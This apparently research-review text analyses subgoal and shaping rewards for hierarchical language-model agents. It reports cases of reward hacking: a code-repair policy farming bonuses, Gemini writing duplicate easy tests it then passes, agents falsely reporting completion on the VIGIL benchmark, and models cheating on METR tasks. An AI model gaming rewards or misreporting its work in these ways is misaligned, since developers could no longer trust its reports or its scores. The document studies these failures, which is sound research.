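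Hounwanou and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a small run on a grid game, where the vocabulary of the completion check did not match the subgoals the language model wrote. They also tested the planner, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, alone on 20 grid tasks. Its plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals a person had listed and contained an average of 5.3 others that matched nothing on the list.

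Their formula has a further gap at the moment when the subgoal changes. The potential depends on the subgoal g as well as the state, and the reward uses the same subgoal in both terms:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

The terms cancel only while g stays the same. Suppose the score is 1 for a completed subgoal and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1. The planner sets "open the fridge", and the executor earns 1 for opening it. The planner then sets "close the fridge", whose score starts at 0, and the executor earns another 1. The executor earns 2 for each round of opening and closing.

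This is an inference from the printed formula, and it requires a planner that keeps setting the same two subgoals. Training the planner on the same reward would encourage this. If the first term used the new subgoal, giving γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), the terms would cancel again. The executor would then earn nothing for finishing a subgoal if the next one starts from zero, so the reward would guide it less.

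### Dense rewards for code repair

A 2026 student project at Stanford compared rewards while keeping the agent and tasks the same. It is a course report on a small experiment, so its numbers need more caution than those of a larger study.

The students trained a small neural network of 6,729 parameters to direct a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as it repaired faulty Python programs. At each step the network chose one of eight actions. Five called the language model, for example to edit the program or write a new test. The other three inspected the program, ran the tests or ended the attempt. Each attempt lasted at most 20 steps.

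The sparse reward was 1 if the network terminated while all the visible tests passed, and 0 otherwise. A cost-aware version also subtracted a small amount at the end for the text generated and the tests run. The dense version added eight terms to the sparse reward, to encourage careful checking:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each reduction of one in the number of failing tests | +0.05 |
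| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Terminating without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Too many redundant tests | −0.02 |

The students trained five networks with each reward and tested them on 29 problems. The action shares and attempt lengths below come from late in training. The last column is the average pass rate, excluding the extreme runs.

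| Reward | Steps spent running tests | Steps that terminate | Attempt length | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | about 9% | 15% | 6.4 steps | 73.6% |
| Cost-aware | 8% | 19% | 5.2 steps | 78.2% |
| Dense | 31% | 4% | 14.5 steps | 0% |

All five networks trained with the dense reward ended with a solve rate of zero. Four of them had solved 80% to 90% of a smaller sample early in training, but three of these had fallen to zero by the 19th of 62 updates and the fourth by the 29th. A policy that chose actions at random solved 48.3%, so training with the dense reward was worse than no training.

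The exact zeros probably exaggerate how far the policy had moved, although the shift away from terminating is clear. The networks' choices during training were still fairly random, and even running the tests took up less than a third of the steps. The final evaluation seems to have used the most probable action each time, so a network that slightly preferred running tests would run them repeatedly and never edit the program.

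The students describe the behaviour as collecting bonuses while avoiding the action that ends the attempt. Their comparison is strong evidence that the dense reward caused the collapse, but weaker evidence about which bonus was responsible. They originally rewarded every test run after an edit, then only the first, and the collapse persisted. Under the restricted rule, running the same tests again earns no bonus and incurs a 0.02 penalty, so the bonus for running tests cannot by itself explain why the networks ran them so often.

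Other terms offered more reward. A new test that caught the bug could earn 0.15 in total, so ten of them would earn 1.5, more than a successful repair. The reward for reducing failures also had no matching penalty for causing them, so breaking ten tests in one edit and repairing them in the next would earn 0.5. Potential-based shaping would penalize the first edit by as much as it rewarded the second. The students did not remove the terms one at a time, so it is unclear whether the networks collected reward in either way.

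The sparse reward avoided the collapse partly because the network learned very little from it. At the end of training, the network's choices were still 94.7% as random as a uniform choice among the eight actions. A single call to Qwen, without a network directing it, solved 79.3% of the problems, about as many as the best-trained network, which used 3.4 calls. The experiment shows that a dense reward can ruin a policy that was doing reasonably well, but it does not identify a reward that makes directing this model worthwhile. The students also point out that they ran only 4,000 steps per network and tested one set of bonuses.

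### Three limits on what the executor can earn

Larger systems limit subgoal rewards in different ways. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus only the first time the executor completes a given subgoal within a plan. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for completing subgoals and only penalises clear errors. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on changes in an estimate of progress. The last column of the table follows from the papers' formulas and ignores discounting.

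| Design | Judge of completion | Payment | Most the executor can gain without finishing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Rule that compares observations | 0.2 for the first completion in each plan | 0.6 per plan, with no limit on plans |
| Diao and colleagues | The model itself | −0.1 for each clear error | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplies labels for a learned progress score | α × the change in the score | α per attempt |

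### Paying once per plan

Fan and colleagues work with Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting iron. A frozen language model writes a plan of three subgoals. The executor is a conventional game-playing network trained with reinforcement learning to act on the screen image and the plan. The game gives it a reward of 1 for each new achievement and 0.1 for each health point it gains.

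The subgoal check compares text descriptions of the game before and after each action to see whether the change matches the subgoal's intended result. This check is harder to fool than a language-model judge because it depends on the game's own state. But a repeated subgoal produces a real change each time, so an accurate check alone would not stop the executor from repeating it.

Fan and colleagues tested the restriction after one million training steps. The score combines the success rates on all 22 achievements, and the ranges are standard deviations.

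| Subgoal reward | Score |
|---|---|
| First completion in each plan | 17.6 ± 1.2 |
| Every completion | 15.5 ± 1.4 |
| None | 16.1 ± 1.1 |

Rewarding the executor every time it completed a subgoal did no better than giving no bonus, and probably slightly worse. This fits their concern that the executor would repeat easy subgoals and explore less. However, they infer this behaviour from the score, and a count of repeated subgoals would be more direct evidence. Rewarding only the first completion beat no bonus by 1.5 points, a modest gain given the spread.

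The limit resets with every new plan, which the system writes every 100 steps or as soon as the executor has completed all three subgoals. If the planner keeps setting three easy subgoals that take 20 steps together, the executor can collect their combined reward of 0.6 five times in 100 steps. That adds up to 3.0, as much as it would earn for three new achievements.

The planner has no training reward for setting easy subgoals, and its instructions are to unlock as many achievements as possible. But it also receives the executor's success rate on each subgoal and favours subgoals with higher rates. Fan and colleagues intend this to move the executor gradually from easy subgoals to hard ones, but it could also keep the planner on subgoals that the executor already does well, which are the easiest to repeat for reward.

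### Penalising only clear errors

In the HIPIF system of Diao and colleagues, one model writes both the subgoals and the actions. After each action, it judges whether it has completed the current subgoal. If so, the system condenses the record of that subgoal to a single result, and the model writes the next subgoal. Completing a subgoal earns no reward, so the model gains nothing directly by declaring one finished too early.

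The task reward is 10, and each of these events costs 0.1:

- the subgoal names no object or place that exists in the environment;
- a subgoal ends on an error message such as "Nothing happens", in an attempt that later succeeds;
- the same action produces the same observation for the third time under one subgoal;
- the output lacks the required structure.

Diao and colleagues chose rules that only penalise, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. This should work against bonus farming, because the most any step can earn from these rules is zero. Each step's training score is the final task reward plus only that step's penalty, so a step earns no credit for helping to avoid later penalties. MONA similarly cuts off rewards from later steps.

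The executor can still avoid a penalty without improving. The count of repeated actions resets with every subgoal, so a model could try a useless action twice, declare the subgoal complete, reword it and try the action twice more. The first rule requires only one real object or place, so "look at the fridge" passes whether or not the task involves a fridge.

A penalty's effect on training also depends on the other attempts in its group. HIPIF rescales the step scores across a group of eight attempts at the same task. If half the steps belong to successful attempts, the standard deviation is about 5, and a penalty of 0.1 moves a step by 0.02 standard deviations. If every attempt succeeds and 5% of steps have a penalty, the same penalty moves a step by about 4.6 standard deviations, so the model learns mainly to avoid penalties. This is reasonable when all eight attempts succeed, but when all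 eight fail, the same rescaling would reward the failed attempts with the fewest penalties.

On ALFWorld, a three-billion-parameter model reached 96.1% success with the penalties and 90.3% with the task reward alone. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the rates were 99.2% and 91.4%. The penalties also improved the smaller model's results by 5.4 points on VirtualHome, which simulates homes, and by 7.8 points on ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld, the smaller model took 16.5 steps per attempt with the penalties and 20.7 without them.

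These results are good evidence that penalising clear errors helps, but not that it prevents hacking, because the comparison version had no subgoal-related reward. A third version that gave a reward of 0.1 for each completed subgoal would show whether the model would start falsely declaring subgoals complete.

### Paying for progress on the web

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind train an agent, MiRA, to use websites such as an online shop or a code repository. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of subgoals for each task and later judges from the record which ones the agent completed. Wang and colleagues convert these judgments into progress labels between 0 and 1. If an agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, step 3 gets a label of 0.5. They then train a second model, the potential critic, to predict the label from the task, the actions so far and the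 current page.

The reward for each step is

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the task reward, P the critic's prediction and α a weight. A detour that raises the predicted progress and then lowers it again earns nothing in total, before discounting. The formula leaves out the γ in Ng, Harada and Russell's version. With γ = 0.99, a rise and fall of 0.3 would therefore leave the agent with about 0.003α. This is a small leak, and since P never exceeds 1, the agent can gain at most α from the progress term in an attempt.

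Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not meet the theorem's strict conditions. The critic also keeps training with the agent, so a given state's potential changes over time. The more practical weakness is that an agent can end on a page that looks like progress. The agent's reward then depends on the critic's mistakes, and the formula does not subtract the final score.

In Wang and colleagues' own test of the subgoals, about 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40% of successful attempts had skipped at least one subgoal. The share of subgoals completed was a better rough measure of progress, ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore treat subgoals as a guide and not as a condition for success. They also take progress labels only from attempts that eventually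 succeeded, so the critic may learn little about attempts that complete subgoals and fail.

A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with MiRA succeeded on 43.0% of 165 web tasks. Without the potential critic, its success rate levelled off at about 35%, or roughly 13 fewer tasks. These are averages over several runs, so the gain is reasonably convincing.

The mix of failures also changed. The share of attempts in which the agent got stuck partway fell from about 33% after training on demonstrations to about 21% with MiRA, while the share in which it stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues explain that training strongly rewards successful endings, so agents learn to stop even when they are unsure. They add that when an attempt reaches the right page, the language-model judge often accepts it without checking the answer.

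They regard this as a better kind of failure than getting stuck, since the agent at least reaches the end of the task. For a user it may be worse, because a stuck agent is easier to notice than a confident wrong answer. The rise also occurred in the other agents they trained, including those without subgoal rewards, so the judge of the final task is the likelier cause. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the best policy for the task reward unchanged, even if that reward is flawed.

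### False claims of completion

Models also misreport completion in tests that involve no training. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated house. The agent sees only through its own camera and is not told when an action succeeds. It has to end each attempt with a report, such as "success" or "open", which the benchmark compares with the true state of the house.

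This produces two scores. World completion is the share of attempts that reach the required state, and benchmark success is the share that also end with a correct final report. The table shows four of the 20 models, each on the same 1,000 attempts.

| Model | World completion | Benchmark success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
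| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |

Doubao and InternVL completed the work about equally often, but InternVL's benchmark success was less than half of Doubao's. InternVL often ran out of steps without reporting anything. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made reports that the state of the house did not support.

Chen and colleagues count false reports separately because a false report does not always change the gap between the two scores. If an agent fails to turn on a lamp but reports success, it scores zero on both, so the gap stays the same. They also gave agents feedback on whether their actions had worked. World completion rose broadly, but wrong or missing reports persisted in models whose reports had not matched their actions before the feedback.

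These errors matter for any system that relies on the executor's report to check subgoals. If the executor also earned a reward for each subgoal it reported as complete, training would reinforce false reports as well as true ones. However, VIGIL is a harder test of reporting than ALFWorld and many coding tools, which tell the agent when an action has failed.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found in June 2026 that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it scores attempts in which the model cheats.

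Neither finding shows that subgoal rewards caused the behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested finished models under one set of rules and did not compare versions trained with and without a subgoal reward, so the false reports could equally come from poor perception, imitation of human text or a flawed reward for the final task.

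## Which training setups make the failure likely

The seven cases use different models, tasks and budgets, so comparisons within a case, where researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same, are stronger evidence than comparisons between cases. In the table, "measured" means researchers observed the failure and gave numbers, "reported" means a developer described it without numbers, and "argued" means it follows from the form of the reward.

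| Case | Who sets the subgoal | Who or what checks it | What earns the planner reward | Does the executor learn? | Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that writes its own tests and then passes them | The model | The same tests, plus a fixed rater | A good rating and, later, passing the tests | Yes | Ten copies of one easy test | Measured |
| Self-play proposers that set tasks for a solver | The proposer | A program run, or agreement among the solver's attempts | Tasks that the solver sometimes fails | Yes | Ambiguous or copied tasks | Measured; cleverer exploits only argued |
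| Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator that starts subagents with nothing to do | The orchestrator | A finish signal that Moonshot does not define | Starting subagents, their finishing, and the task result | No | Empty subtasks, or no delegation | Reported |
| EAGLET: plans that earn reward because the executor is strong | The planner | Nobody | The executor's improvement with the plan | No | Reward for plans that did not help | Argued, with a small ablation |
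| HiPER and option-critic: subgoals replaced at every step | The model | Nobody | The task result, minus a penalty for keeping a subgoal in HiPER's published version | Yes | Subgoals that last one step | Measured, but disputed for HiPER |
| Goedel-Code-Prover: scoring how a proof is broken into lemmas | The planner | Lean and random inputs | Lemmas simpler than the theorem | Yes, by imitation | Restated, false or unused lemmas | Argued |
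| Executors that collect subgoal rewards without progress | A developer or a fixed planner | Rules or tests | Nothing; the executor earns the bonuses | Yes | Bonuses without finished tasks | Measured in a small student project |

The table cannot show how often trained planners fail, because each case is known for a failure that somebody saw or expected.

### Subgoal reward and task reward

Subgoal rewards do the most damage when an agent can earn them repeatedly. Repeatable bonuses ruined the code-repair networks and did not help in Crafter. Rewards that limited repetition helped both in Crafter and with the web agent MiRA.

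Removing subgoal rewards does not guarantee useful subgoals. *CoDA* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as both planner and executor on questions that can take several Wikipedia searches to answer. The executor searches and writes a short summary of each finished subtask, and the planner sees only the question and these summaries. Both roles receive the same reward, given for the whole attempt.

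That reward has three parts. The answer reward runs from −3 to 3, depending on how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one (the F1 score). The format reward gives at most 2 points for correctly structured output, and the refinement reward is given when the executor's summaries contain the correct answer. With the answer reward alone, the agent often answered without searching or using the executor. Its average F1 score on seven question sets was 0.190, compared with 0.452 when the format reward was added and 0.500 with all three parts.

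Liu and colleagues call this "severe reward hacking", but the label doesn't fit, because an agent that had hacked the reward would score well on it. The same planner and executor scored 0.42 when they followed prompts without any reinforcement learning, so training on the answer reward seems to have more than halved the score it was meant to raise. The idle executor looks more like serial collapse in Kimi K2.5.

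The format reward largely fixed the problem, though it could also encourage empty subtasks. Half of it rewards well-formed planner output, which includes a direct answer, so any extra incentive to delegate must come from the half that rewards well-formed executor output. The printed definition doesn't specify what an attempt that never uses the executor receives for that half. If it receives nothing, one pointless subtask earns 1 point, as much as the planner would gain by raising its F1 score by about 0.17. Liu and colleagues measure the answers and report no check for trivial or redundant subtasks.

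### Setting and checking by the same model

The test-writing experiment is the best evidence against rewarding a model for passing its own check. The separate rater did not prevent the failure in that experiment, so an independent judge is not enough if the planner can get more reward from a check it controls.

Agreement between a model's own answers is no safer, as the ungated self-play runs of Pu and colleagues demonstrated.

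Zhang describes a related risk from the survey of multi-agent training. If the judge and the agent come from the same family of models, they can drift together until the judge's score gives the developer no information. Benchmarks can detect this drift but do not prevent it. CriticLean, one of the few methods that address the cause, trains the judge on Lean's verdicts instead of another model's preferences.

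Self-checking appears to do less harm when no reward depends on it, as in HIPIF, though its developers did not test a version that rewarded completion.

### Rewards that count subgoals

A reward that grows with the number of subgoals gives the planner an incentive to pad, but it may not learn to do so. Moonshot reports padding by Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, whereas Explorer-Zero's proposer apparently did not add irrelevant steps.

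A threshold limits the gain from padding a plan with extra calls. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* describes a reward with four parts, for accuracy, format, diversity and efficiency. The diversity part averages two yes-or-no rewards, one of which depends on whether the number of parallel calls in a round reaches a set level, so calls beyond that level earn nothing more. However, because the four parts have equal weight, an attempt with a wrong answer and full marks for diversity would earn as much as one with a right answer and no marks for diversity, leaving efficiency aside.

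Counting can also discourage padding. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, reward a planner for matching a human-written decomposition of a question. Their system turns each subquestion into a vector, pairs the planner's subquestions with the human's one to one, and keeps the pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.8. The reward is

R = 2M / (G + H)

where M is the number of matched pairs, G the number of subquestions the planner wrote, and H the number in the human version. If both versions contain the same two subquestions, the reward is 1. A third, irrelevant subquestion reduces it to 0.8, and a fourth to 0.67. A duplicate has the same effect because each human subquestion can match only once.

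Chen and colleagues report that the planner learned to avoid over-decomposition, citing a fall in its average response length during training and one example. To find the maternal grandfather of King Antiochus X Eusebes, an untrained model asked who his mother was, who her father was, and how that man was related to Antiochus. The trained planner left out the last question. This evidence is indirect, because responses can get shorter when the subquestions are shorter rather than fewer, and the prompt already limited every plan to between two and four subquestions. Counting needless subquestions before and after training would be a better test.

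There is better evidence that the plans are useful. Chen and colleagues trained the executor separately to imitate good examples, so they could compare planners with the same executor. Training the planner raised the average share of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions from 33.6% to 37.6% with a seven-billion-parameter model, and from 24.2% to 33.5% with a three-billion-parameter model. The planner's reward never included the final answer, so the improvement did not come directly from training on that measure.

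This reward requires a human decomposition for every training question, and Chen and colleagues used 10,473 of them. They argue that a complex question has many valid decompositions, but their reward compares the planner's output with only one. It allows for different wording and order, but gives a low score to a sound plan that breaks the question down differently.

### Frozen and learning executors

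A frozen executor cannot learn to be lazy or to declare its work finished too early. Zhang describes freezing the subagents as the cheapest and most common arrangement, and the safest for credit assignment, because only the orchestrator's decisions receive updates. But the planner can still learn bad behavior, such as the spurious parallelism that arose with frozen subagents. Freezing also prevents the executor from improving.

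*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026) compares training both a planner and an executor with training only one and freezing the other. The planner breaks a request into subtasks, each naming a tool and its arguments, and the executor makes the calls. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, accuracy was 61.1% with both trained, 53.3% with only the executor trained and 50.3% with only the planner trained. On API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark, the figures were 75.5%, 73.0% and 67.5%.

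The trained planner contributed less than these gaps suggest. The trained executor scored 59.2% and 73.4% on the two benchmarks without any planner, so the planner added only about two points. On the Berkeley benchmark's multi-turn tasks, the executor scored 20.5% alone and 18.8% with the planner. The low score with a frozen executor may also be due more to that executor's lack of training than to freezing in general. Moonshot, by contrast, froze subagents that came from already trained versions of Kimi.

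Yang and colleagues want the planner to fit its subtasks to what the executor can do. This could lead the planner to write subtasks that are too easy, since it can suit a weak executor simply by asking for less. Their planner's reward limits this risk by comparing the executor's calls with a reference sequence, so an easy subtask that leads to the wrong call gets no execution reward.

The execution part of the printed reward averages over the calls the executor made instead of the calls in the reference. A plan that stops after one correct call when the reference has three would therefore get the full execution score, though it could lose reward for the arguments it left out.

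The other part of the reward counts how many correct argument values appear anywhere in the plan. In the paper's example, a user asks to add migraines to a medical profile and gives a username and password. A plan that copied the request word for word would contain all three values and earn 3 points, while execution can earn at most 1. The copied request would be a degenerate subgoal, like the theorem restated as its own lemma in Goedel-Code-Prover. These are inferences from the formulas, and Yang and colleagues do not report either behaviour.

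On 150 API-Bank tasks, 1.5% of the tool calls made by the paper's system were redundant, compared with 11.9% for a single-level agent. Successful tasks took only 1.04 calls on average, so there was little to decompose, and the paper reports no check for subtasks that were too easy.

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a list of subgoals and then carry them out, and trains these two roles in turn instead of at the same time. In the planning phase, the system runs each candidate list once and trains the planner on the return from that run. In the execution phase, it takes the list with the highest return, makes several attempts to follow it and trains the executor on the results.

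With a seven-billion-parameter model, alternating between planner and executor training gave success rates of 92.1% on ALFWorld and 84.1% on WebShop, compared with 85.3% and 74.8% when both roles learned together. This is reasonable evidence that a planner learns better when its executor stays fixed while the planner is being evaluated. The executor stays fixed only briefly, though, because the two roles share weights and each planning update can change the executor too.

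HiMAC's executor decides when it has finished a subgoal and writes a marker to move on to the next. Replacing the marker with a fixed number of steps per subgoal reduced ALFWorld success to 88.2%, so the executor's judgement was useful. The executor gets no direct reward for writing the marker, which removes the usual incentive to falsely claim that a subgoal is finished. But the system ends and penalises an attempt if the executor takes too long to write the marker, so it has some incentive to write it early when it is uncertain.

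Jin and colleagues also describe a natural curriculum. A weak executor succeeds only with simple plans, so training favours short plans at first and longer ones as the executor improves. This is the same pull towards easy subgoals as in the mug example, but they expect it to correct itself. The evidence for the full cycle is thin, since they compare one plan from early in training with one from late in training. The late plan, for putting a candle in the toilet, ends with a step to look around and confirm success, which they interpret as self-verification. The step could also be a redundant subgoal, because looking changes nothing in the house, and they report no check that would distinguish the two.

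### Outcome gating

None of the cases compares a gated subgoal reward with an ungated one for the same planner, so the evidence for gating is indirect. CoDA comes closest with its refinement reward, which is given for a summary only if it contains the correct answer. Adding this reward raised the average F1 score from 0.452 to 0.500. Zhang describes two methods, MATPO and Agent Lightning, that limit redundant tool calls by tying the reward for a call to the result of the task.

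Gating is effective against subgoals that pass their checks but do not help complete the task. It does not remove waste, such as idle subagents, from successful attempts. It also delays the reward until the task is done, which Goedel-Code-Prover was designed to avoid.

MONA seems to take the opposite approach to gating, because it stops later rewards from reaching earlier steps. Gating assumes that the final reward is accurate and uses it to constrain the subgoal reward, but in the test-writing experiment the final reward was inaccurate because the model had written the tests itself. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a way to trade multi-step hacks for single-step ones, which are easier to address. Developers have more reason to use gating when they have a reliable final test, and MONA when they do not.

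### Annealing

Only Kimi K2.5 uses annealing, and Moonshot published no run without it. Zhang points out that if a reward is strong enough to get an orchestrator to delegate, the orchestrator can also exploit it later. In the works the survey covers, developers set all these reward weights by hand, and Zhang found no method that adjusts them automatically during training.

Annealing suits rewards that an agent can farm, but it could undo remedies for drift. If a developer gradually removed STAC's penalty for replacing subgoals early, HiPER's subgoals would probably collapse again. A developer may therefore need to phase out farmable rewards but keep those that counter drift.

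### Whether denser rewards invite more hacking

Zhang proposes a general explanation for many of these failures. A developer can reward only the final result, or add rewards based on individual steps, tool calls and a judge's opinion. The added rewards give training more information, but a policy can raise each one without doing the task. In Zhang's example, a reward with four parts gives the policy four ways to increase it, and only the task result is based on ground truth.

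In support of this, Zhang notes that methods with many extra rewards, such as MALT and SHARP, typically report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few, such as Dr. MAS and Puppeteer. Zhang presents this only as a hypothesis, because the methods were not tested under comparable conditions. Researchers may also add rewards because a task is hard to learn, in which case the smaller gains would come from the difficulty of the task.

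Others argue that the task reward alone is too sparse to train a planner. *Kimi K2.5* calls outcome rewards sparse and noisy. Chen and colleagues add that when one final reward trains both planning and search, a search error can discourage a correct plan.

Zhang's own survey strengthens this objection. If every decision in an attempt shares the credit from one final result, it can become harder to tell how much each decision contributed as attempts get longer. Most academic methods in the survey train on attempts of up to about a hundred decisions, while Kimi K2.5's attempts can reach 1,500 steps. Results from short attempts may therefore make a plain task reward look more practical than it is.

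Extra rewards ruined the code-repair networks but helped CoDA and MiRA. A single reward can also be hacked. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a proposer rewarded only for the solver's pass rate eventually writes artificially complex problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

The source of the signal seems to matter more than its density. APEX-Searcher relies on human plans, Goedel-Code-Prover on Lean and CoDA on known answers, none of which the planner can change. By contrast, the planner controlled Kimi K2.5's subagent count and Gemini's own tests. This pattern is only suggestive, because the systems differ in many other ways. Outside signals can also be wrong, as when invalid DeepSeek proofs passed Lean's usual checks.

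### Gaming, drift and missing credit

Specification gaming requires a stated objective that the useless behaviour satisfies. Gemini's repeated tests are the clearest example, because the comparison with MONA links them to the reward. The copied theorems in *CompassPlay* and DeepSeek's empty proofs also qualify. Moonshot's description of spurious parallelism fits too, but it is a developer's report without published numbers. Bonus collection in code repair probably counts, although the students did not establish which bonus caused it.

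A planner would be gaming its reward if it learned to write useless lemmas because they scored well, which Goedel-Code-Prover's score is designed to prevent. It would also be gaming its reward if it learned to copy requests or cut plans short for the same reason, as Yang and colleagues' formulas would allow.

When only the task result earns reward, subgoals that change at every step are a form of drift. Serial collapse in Kimi K2.5 and the idle executor in CoDA are also drift, because the agent stopped using one of its levels without earning a better score. HiPER, which penalizes the agent for keeping a subgoal, remains the borderline case.

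EAGLET addresses a problem of missing credit, and the laziness of ReMA's executors is the same kind of problem. In both cases the task reward was accurate, and a stricter subgoal check would not have helped. The developer has to measure what each role contributed, for example by running the executor with and without the plan.
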